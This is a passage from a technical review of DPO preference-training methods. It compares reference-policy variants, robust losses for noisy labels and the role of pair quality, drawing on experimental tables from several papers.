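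There is little independent evidence for adaptive β. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested 20 preference losses on grade-school maths, and β-DPO did not significantly beat ordinary DPO. A program can check the answers to maths problems, so their labels are probably cleaner than those in chat data, leaving less for an adaptive β to correct.

### Correct rewards and the wrong order

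The DPO loss depends on how much the policy's probabilities change relative to the reference policy, but the trained model generates answers using only its own probabilities. The implicit reward can therefore rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

Call the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's the gap. The policy has a gap and so does the reference, and DPO's margin is β times the difference between them:

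margin = β · (policy gap − reference gap)

Suppose the reference gap is −5, which means the reference makes the rejected response e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the preferred one. Training then raises the policy gap to −2. With β = 1, the margin is −2 − (−5) = 3, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. But the policy still makes the rejected response about 7 times as likely as the preferred one. The gradient weight is now σ(−3), or about 0.05, so the pair contributes little gradient to correct the order.

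Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how far the loss must fall. The order is correct once the policy gap reaches zero. If the rejected response leads by c under the reference, the margin at that point is βc, so the loss on the pair has to fall to −log σ(βc). It starts at 0.69 and has to reach these values:

| Lead of the rejected response, c | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
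|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.007 | practically zero |

Large leads are common because token log-probabilities add up over the response. A lead of 50 over a 200-token response is only 0.25 per token. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs whose order was hardest to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones.

Researchers trained three models on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked 1,000 training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ordered wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening margins on pairs already in the right order.

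Finished models also ranked responses poorly. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On one validation set, it was 42% for Zephyr and 40% for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF. If training had reached the optimum of its objective, Zephyr would have scored about 99% at a typical β. The low scores therefore come mostly from training that stops far short of the optimum.

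Even the optimal policy, which is the same for DPO and RLHF, can rank two responses in the wrong order if β is large. In the example with a reference gap of −5, when β = 1, the optimal policy gives the right response a higher probability only if more than 99.3% of people prefer it. When β = 0.1, about 62% is enough.

### What ranking accuracy measures

A model can have a ranking accuracy below 50% without preferring bad answers, because longer responses have lower total probabilities and people tend to prefer longer responses. When Chen and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over tokens, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 42% to 54%. In most cases, a model also writes neither of the two responses being ranked, so how it ranks them matters less than the quality of the answers it does write.

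The β experiments confirm that correct ordering and good answers are different things. Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for Mistral on held-out UltraFeedback pairs:

| β | Implicit reward is correct | Policy order is correct | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
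| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

A smaller β improves the policy's ordering throughout, but the quality of its answers falls in the last row. This is even clearer with Tulu, whose ranking accuracy was highest, at 68%, in the run that produced degenerate text.

Chen and colleagues saw the same reversal within a single training run. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference, but then win rate fell as ranking accuracy kept rising. They also varied the reference's weight in the loss from zero to twice its normal value, and found that the two measures were more closely correlated at higher weights. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a team that selected checkpoints by it could easily end up with a worse model.

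### Ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, call the early loss of gradient weight "premature satisfaction". Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative:

margin = β · (policy gap − max(0, reference gap))

They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it has nothing to do with Hybrid Preference Optimization, the method that adds a KL penalty on the policy's own text. This table shows gradient weights at β = 1 for the earlier pair and for one that the reference orders correctly:

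| Reference gap | Policy gap | DPO | No reference | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| +5 | +2 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Hybrid-DPO always applies the larger of the two other weights. It keeps training on the first pair until the policy orders it correctly, and on the second pair it still pulls the policy back towards the reference. At β = 0.1 the weights for the first pair are much closer, 0.43 under DPO and 0.55 under Hybrid-DPO. At usual settings, the change therefore matters only when the gaps are tens of units wide, as they can be in long responses.

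Yuan and colleagues computed reference gaps on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Stronger references had fewer negative gaps, but the version given preference training with SimPO still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

In a comparison with identical settings, Hybrid-DPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% with practically the same training time, and its answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. Hybrid-DPO's updates to the policy are never weaker than DPO's, so it acts partly like DPO with a weaker constraint to the reference policy. Lowering β would also have raised ranking accuracy, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of Hybrid-DPO's new objective from the effect of a weaker constraint.

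For their main benchmark results, Yuan and colleagues tuned DPO over two values of β and two learning rates. They also strengthened Hybrid-DPO with a SimPO-trained reference and a fixed extra margin that every pair had to exceed. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO | SimPO | Full Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base 7B | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
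| Llama 3 Base 8B | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that figure is for the full version, which first requires a complete SimPO run. On the two Llama models, the full version gained 8.9 points over DPO, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates. Removing both additions reduced that gain by 4.2 points. That leaves a substantial gain of 4.7 points from the change to the reference gap, which takes one line of code.

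Hybrid-DPO assumes that when the label and the reference disagree, the label is right. If the label is wrong, DPO's falling weight protects the policy, and Hybrid-DPO removes that protection. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may amplify noise, but they did not test it with deliberately swapped labels. It could matter a good deal, because error rates of 20–40% are common in preference data.

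### Borrowing a stronger reference

Another way to reduce these conflicts is to use a better model as the reference. Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral and Tulu models again with two stronger references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over all values of β:

| Reference | Score of the reference itself | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tulu 2 7B after DPO |
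|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own SFT version | 7.57 and 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral gained 4 points with the stronger Mistral model as its reference. With the same reference, Tulu scored lower than before DPO, and its output was degenerate when β was 0.1 or lower. Llama 3 was by far the strongest of the three references, but it did not help Mistral and improved Tulu by less than a point, which is within the error.

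Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference must be compatible with the model it guides. The two Mistral models come from the same base model, and Tulu descends from an earlier Llama. The conclusion is plausible, but four combinations are too few to establish it, and compatibility has no accepted measure. The reference and the model it guides do not need the same tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens, because Tulu and Llama 3 use different ones.

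The form of the loss suggests that DPO partly copies the reference when it is not the model the policy starts from. Every margin starts at zero if the policy starts from the reference, but at other values if the reference is another model. If the reference has a gap of +3 on a pair and the policy has a gap of 0, the margin at β = 1 is −3 and the gradient weight is 0.95. Training then strongly increases the policy's gap until it passes the reference's. With a large β, the loss on the pair falls to nearly zero soon after that point, so the policy mainly learns to match the reference's preferences. This fits the results for Mistral, which scored 18.74 even at β = 10 and came within 0.3 points of its reference without passing it.

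It also fits the change in the best β, since a constraint that is too strong with a weak reference can work well with a good one. Mistral and Tulu both did best at β = 1 with their most helpful borrowed reference, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 when each served as its own reference.

### Training a guide first

A team without a suitable stronger model can make its own reference. Pan and colleagues call their procedure Pre-DPO:

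1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO.
2. Keep the result as a frozen "guiding" reference.
3. Return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide.

They see the reference as setting the weight of each pair. In ordinary DPO, all weights start at 0.5. With a guide, a pair starts with a high weight if the first run raised the log-probability gap between its preferred and rejected responses, and with a low weight if the first run lowered it. At β = 0.05, raising the gap by 40 gives a starting weight of 0.88, and lowering it by 40 gives 0.12. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model was able to learn in the first.

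| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Pre-DPO beat the method that produced its guide in all eight cases, by 2.5 points on average. Several of the gains are within the error, but their consistency is hard to attribute to chance. Extra computation does not explain the gains either, since two epochs of ordinary DPO used as much computation as Pre-DPO and scored 11.0% and 35.2% on the two Llama models.

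The explanation for the gains is less certain. If the guide helps by identifying which pairs are learnable, it should work best on the pairs it was trained on. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. On one half, DPO scored 13.9% with the guide trained on that half, 12.9% with the other guide and 11.6% with no guide. On the other half, the three scores were nearly the same, between 13.8% and 14.1%.

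Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO also differ on how to weight pairs that the reference orders wrongly. Pan and colleagues want the reference to lower the weight of these pairs, because they may be too hard or may contradict the rest of the data. Yuan and colleagues want to raise it, because the policy has most to learn there. A low weight protects against wrong labels, while a high weight helps when the label is right and the model has not yet learned it. The two methods are compatible in practice, since the full Hybrid-DPO uses a preference-trained reference much like a guide, which accounted for about 4 points of its advantage.

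### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference while training continues, an approach they call trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO. In a soft update, the reference's parameters become a mixture after every step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

In a hard update, the current policy replaces the reference every τ steps. Both versions stop tying the policy to the SFT model, so it can move far from that model over training, as long as it stays close to the latest reference.

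They argue that updating the reference policy during training counteracts overoptimization. The DPO loss flattens as the margin m grows, because its curvature contains the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. They suggest that if the preferred response has started to lose probability by then, the flat loss does little to reverse the decline. A hard update, which replaces the reference policy with the current policy, resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

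This explanation is incomplete, because the renewed push still acts only on the difference between the two responses and doesn't specifically raise the probability of the preferred one. But the predicted effect did occur when Gorbatovski and colleagues ran each method 100 times on a toy problem, the small decision tree from the earlier work on overoptimization. DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training pair, while both versions of TR-DPO lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred one.

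TR-DPO's results on language models depend on the setting. In 12 comparisons with DPO on Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4, TR-DPO's answers won more often in eight and DPO's in four. TR-DPO used soft updates in three of its four losses, and it lost both summarization comparisons with the largest model.

The gains on Llama 3 Base look much larger. TR-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones, compared with 18.2% for DPO. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another group's paper instead of rerunning it. When Yuan and colleagues trained both methods themselves, TR-DPO still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, with 31.8% against 24.3% for DPO. TR-DPO was also ahead on their other three models, by 1.4 to 5.8 points.

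Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared quality at equal distances from the SFT model. They trained the smallest Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data at several values of β, and GPT-4 scored its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Close to the SFT model, DPO and TR-DPO scored equally well. As the distance grew, DPO's quality fell sooner, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β in DPO therefore did not achieve the same result as TR-DPO.

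Pan and colleagues object that updating the reference frequently weakens regularization and makes the pairs' weights nearly equal. The arithmetic supports them. With α = 0.6 and steps of equal size, the reference trails the policy by less than one step after each update, so margins stay close to zero and weights close to 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weights altogether, summaries collapsed into a repeated word. The TR-DPO runs did not collapse, which suggests that nearly equal weights are tolerable in a short run with small steps, but not necessarily in longer runs.

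A moving reference can also carry errors forward. In Fu and Xue's three-round experiments, swapping 10% of the labels turned the third round's gain into a loss. They attribute this to mistakes that enter the policy in one round and become part of the reference in the next. Their method to address this, TPMM-DPO, makes each new reference a weighted average of all earlier policies' parameters, with learned weights. With 10% of the labels swapped, the final model beat the SFT model 68.4% of the time, more often than ordinary iterative DPO did. An extra term in the loss spreads the weight over several policies. Without it, the weight concentrated on a single policy and the win rate was 63.0%.

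### Doing without a reference

Removing the reference policy saves memory and computation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that using a reference doubles memory use and the number of forward passes, although computing the reference log-probabilities in advance avoids most of this. Without the reference, the loss compares the probabilities directly, so the implicit reward no longer conflicts with them.

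The simplest version deletes the reference terms from the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) )

Liu and colleagues prove that this corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. In effect, the loss still has a reference, but one that considers every text equally likely, including gibberish. They trained Mistral with this loss and compared it with DPO, each at its best β:

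| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 score | Ranking accuracy | Mean tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744 | 100 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

Without a reference, the model ordered more pairs correctly, but its answers were worse than DPO's and twice as long. The best β was 10,000 times DPO's. At β = 100, the gradient weight is close to zero once the preferred response leads by 0.05, so a pair has little effect on training almost as soon as the model orders it correctly, which partly replaces the function of the reference.

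The loss in the last row divides each response's probability by the probability the SFT model gives it without the prompt. Although this reference doesn't depend on the prompt, it kept answers nearly as short as DPO's. The answers were not as good as DPO's, however, so using prompt-specific reference probabilities also improves quality.

Practical reference-free methods put another restraint in place of the reference. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires a minimum gap. ORPO adds an SFT loss on the preferred response:

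L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ log σ( log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)] )

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, normalized for length, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The original method applies this loss to a base model without a separate SFT step.

ORPO's reputation for outperforming DPO rested partly on a comparison with a DPO model whose β had not been tuned. A Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of the 13.42 scored by Zephyr, which was trained using DPO with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.25. This lead of about 1.5 points is too small to prove that DPO is better, but the comparison no longer supports the claim that ORPO is better.

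Results comparing SimPO with tuned DPO are mixed. Pan and colleagues searched widely for the best settings of both methods. SimPO then scored higher on the two base models, by 2.6 and 9.9 points, while DPO scored higher on the two Instruct models, by 2.5 and 0.5 points. They suggest that SimPO's length normalization explains the difference. The base models were trained on UltraFeedback pairs, in which the shorter response was on average 47% shorter than the longer one. The Instruct models were trained on pairs of their own answers, where the difference was only 22–30%, so normalization had less to correct. But Yuan and colleagues, whose search was narrower, found that SimPO beat DPO on all four models they tested, including two Instruct models.

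### Fair comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained eight methods using the same procedure, starting each from the same SFT model and tuning its learning rate and β. ORPO normally has neither an SFT step nor a β, so they added both.

ORPO performed much better with a separate SFT step. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% when trained with ORPO's original loss. Running SFT first and then training only on ORPO's comparison term raised this to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Tuning β added a further 3.5 points in a related setup.

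After tuning, most differences between the methods disappeared. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, including DPO (91.2%), SimPO (91.6%) and ORPO (90.2%). On UltraFeedback, ORPO did best overall with Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B, IPO scored highest on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions.

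Whether a score used a reference made no consistent difference. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the four methods that compare the two responses in a pair (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) did better on every measure than the four that push the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so this split would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

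A reference policy seemed to help when the starting model had little supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO and IPO did better than the other methods when the model was trained on only 1–5% of the usual SFT data, but not when it was trained on 10% or more.

Li ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, mostly on grade-school maths. At 1.5 billion parameters, 20 preference losses with five runs each produced no significant winner over DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. At 7 billion, SimPO came first among the methods tested:

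| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li attributes the reversal to model size and concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one percentage point. The data support a weaker claim, because real differences of a few points could have gone undetected. The test corrected for 19 comparisons with DPO, which made it so strict that ORPO's average lead of 4 points was not significant. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is 2 points on 1,319 problems, which is within the margin of error.

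Li also used β = 0.1 for the main runs, but the effect of β depends on the loss. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, so it needs a much larger β. Pan and colleagues found 2.5 best on all four of their models. At 0.1, SimPO keeps training toward per-token gaps 25 times as wide as at 2.5. Its failure on the small model may therefore be due to this setting rather than the lack of a reference policy.

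*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with four alternatives, including IPO and ORPO, in a smaller test on another task, writing Amazon reviews in the style of particular users. Again, none was consistently better than DPO, and several were noticeably worse at reproducing the wording of the real reviews.

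## Dependence on the preference pairs

The choice of preference pairs can change the result of DPO a great deal, while switching to another loss often makes little difference once β is tuned. The result depends on how closely the pairs resemble the model's own outputs, how many labels are wrong, how good the two responses in each pair are, and how often each comparison appears.

### Pairs that do not match the model

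Xu and colleagues studied mismatch between a model's earlier training data and its preference pairs. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that has little in common with SafeRLHF.

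The dataset's own evaluation models scored the results. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model before DPO | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
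| DPO on self-generated responses, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on self-generated responses, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and made the answers more helpful. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a closer match between the model and the data. But this SFT also directly teaches the model to answer safely, so some of the gain would probably have appeared without DPO.

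Pairs in which both responses are unsafe train the model to favour one unsafe answer over another, and removing them improved both the safety and helpfulness scores. Helpfulness decided the label only in pairs where both responses were safe. Removing those pairs as well raised safety by a further 15 points, much as CHES filtering had raised refusal rates, but lowered helpfulness by 5.3 points.

In the last DPO experiment, the model with the extra SFT generated new responses and a reward model labelled them. Xu and colleagues repeated this for four rounds, each time using the latest policy as the reference. Almost every answer was safe from the second round on, but helpfulness stayed near −3. Because the rounds changed the labels and the reference as well as the source of the responses, they do not isolate the effect of a better match between the model and the preference data. PPO did well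 even when it started from the mismatched Alpaca model, which suggests that the mismatch is a bigger problem for DPO than for PPO.

A small share of the model's own text can help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) mixed rejected responses written by the model into UltraFeedback pairs from other sources. A 10% share raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain.

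### How a wrong label acts on the gradient

A wrong label reverses the direction of the DPO update, so the step favours the worse response. Wrong labels also gain weight as the model improves. If the model has correctly learned to prefer one response by a margin of 2, a correct label has a gradient weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. A wrong label changes the margin in the loss to −2, which gives a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, about seven times as large.

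If 20% of the labels on many similar pairs are wrong, the average push at this margin is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.88 = −0.08, which reduces the margin. The pushes balance at a margin of 1.39, or at 0.41 if 40% of the labels are wrong. Random errors in fewer than half the labels therefore weaken what the model learns from similar pairs but don't reverse it, unless the model memorizes individual pairs.

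### Correcting for random errors

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with a known probability ε, independently of the pair. Their robust DPO loss (rDPO) for a pair with margin m is

L_rDPO = [ −(1−ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, the label-smoothing loss, has the same two terms, but with a minus sign before the second and no division. The difference matters because the rDPO loss, averaged over correct and wrong labels, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The table shows the gradient weights at a true margin of 2 when 20% of labels are wrong:

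| Loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, wrong label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

The average push of 0.12 under rDPO equals what DPO would give if every label were correct. rDPO achieves this by adding ε/(1−2ε) to every weight, including those of wrong labels, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. As a result, it needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, according to the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

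The correction also makes overfitting worse on pairs with a single label. DPO's weight approaches zero as the margin grows, but rDPO's never falls below ε/(1−2ε), so the loss on such a pair has no lower bound. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the first 20 tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations with a score of up to 1. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. These are the average rewards after 1,000 steps:

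| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

Noisy labels also affected RLHF, so sensitivity to wrong labels is not specific to DPO. PPO's reward fell from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.78 with noisy ones, and training the reward model with the corrected loss raised the reward to 0.94.

This test suits rDPO because the errors were random flips at a known rate, whereas people disagree more often about close pairs than about obvious ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compared rDPO with DPO using human labels. It trained two models on three datasets and measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's. rDPO averaged 56.3% on the smaller model and 73.5% on the larger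 one, compared with 58.4% and 73.7% for DPO. These averages come from single runs, but they show no sign of the large advantage that rDPO had with artificial noise.

### Preparing for the worst labels

Distributionally robust DPO makes no assumption about how errors arise. It minimizes the loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. Earlier versions let the prompts and responses vary as well as the labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this guards against prompts and responses that rarely occur, so they vary only the labels.

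Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first response. If the model currently favours that response, the loss uses a lower share:

worst-case share = q − √( ρ · q(1−q) )

If the model favours the other response, the sign changes to plus. The setting ρ controls how cautious the loss is. At ρ = 0.1, a share of 99% becomes 96% and a share of 80% becomes 67%. A share of 60% becomes 45%, so the loss pushes the model away from whichever response it favours and is lowest when the margin is zero. At this setting, the model learns no preference from pairs on which fewer than about 65% of people agree.

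When q is 0 or 1, the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. It therefore makes no difference on the usual dataset with one label per pair, unless a team first smooths the labels or estimates q from several judgments.

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with labels from a reward model and flipped the preferences at two rates. DrDPO is one of the earlier robust versions. The table gives win rates in per cent, with ρ = 0.03 for DPO-PRO:

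| Judge | Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| | DrDPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| | DPO-PRO | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| | DrDPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| | DPO-PRO | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |

DPO-PRO came last with both judges when a realistic 30% of preferences were flipped, although Kim and colleagues conclude that it is more robust to noise. It was ahead with both judges only when 60% were flipped. At that rate most labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them naturally does less damage.

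In a second task, a Llama 3 model wrote rules for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health programme. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. With clean labels, however, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Robustness cannot explain such a large improvement from worse labels, so this test is probably too noisy to rank the methods.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

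Afzali and colleagues reduce the influence of doubtful pairs instead of correcting their labels. They train a small annotator model on 30% of the human labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. Each pair's loss is then multiplied by

C = 2σ(d) − 1

where d is the difference between the annotator's scores for the two responses. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

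The annotators agreed with human labels on only 63–69% of pairs. Yet DPO with these weighted labels did better on average than DPO with the full set of human labels, both on a 1.3-billion-parameter model (68.8% versus 66.4%) and on a 7-billion-parameter model (70.6% versus 65.1%). Weighting also did better on average than keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs (72.3% versus 68.5%).

The starting models also differed, because Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the responses its own annotator preferred. The scores measure improvement over these starting models, so they do not directly compare final quality. The method also favours pairs with a wide gap in quality. Its success could come from fewer wrong labels, wider gaps, or better preferred responses.

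### Whether the preferred response or the contrast matters more

Pan and colleagues separated the last two explanations. They gave each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and built pairs of controlled quality. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after SFT, with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives its win rate after DPO, averaged over three runs:

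| Quality of the response that varies | Preferred response varies, rejected is worst | Rejected response varies, preferred is best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points. Making the rejected response worse, from high to worst, added only 2.9. Both changes also widen the gap between the responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets in which quality and gap varied separately. Scores from the reward model are negative here, and higher is better:

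| Average score of preferred responses | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Throughout the table, the win rate rises with the quality of the preferred responses. Better preferred responses add 8.7 and 7.1 points when the gaps are similar, while a wider gap adds 1.4 and 0.8 points when the preferred responses are identical.

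Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

They take this as evidence that preferred responses matter more, but the experiments are better evidence, because the formula treats the two distributions symmetrically. Doubling how often a response appears among the preferred ones has the same effect as halving how often it appears among the rejected ones.

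A second result does favour the preferred responses in the special case where they are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of about one half. The downward push on the rejected responses then averages to zero, because raising the probability of some of the policy's own samples always lowers that of others. Only the push towards the preferred responses remains, which is ordinary SFT with a weak KL penalty.

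In their test of this case, SFT on the best responses reached a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with freshly written rejected responses reached 37.6%. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses had reached 36.5%, so the rejected responses added very little on this benchmark. They seem to matter more on other benchmarks. Ordinary DPO scored about 3 points higher than SFT on tests of knowledge and instruction following, and 5 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

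The preferred responses in this study came largely from other models and were much better than the starting model's own, so imitating them was bound to help. When a model writes both responses in each pair, it has less to gain from imitating the preferred one and has to learn more from the contrast between the two. The finding should therefore hold best for datasets whose preferred responses come from stronger models.

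### Adding ratings to the labels

A preference label does not record how much better the preferred response is. Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, also contain a rating for each response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces two losses that use the rating gap g, the difference between the two responses' ratings.

Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats DPO's derivation:

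L_RDPO = −log σ( m − (β/β₁) · g )

Here β₁ is smaller when the ratings are more trustworthy. The loss requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger rating gap. If β/β₁ is 0.5, a pair with a gap of 2 starts training with a weight of 0.73, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 starts with 0.52.

The other loss, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap, with variance V:

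L_ML-RDPO = −log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

The squared term gives every pair a finite best margin, even if all its labels agree. With g = 1, the best margin is about 1.2 at V = 1 and 2.1 at V = 10. RDPO has no such limit, so it doesn't prevent the overfitting caused by one-sided labels.

The main theoretical benefit of accurate ratings is that they reduce the data needed. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the number of pairs required by the known guarantee for DPO grows with e^(4R), a factor of about 3,000 at R = 2. Viano and colleagues prove guarantees for both methods without this exponential factor, and these still hold when the ratings are somewhat inaccurate. The comparison is between upper bounds, so it does not prove that DPO needs that many pairs.

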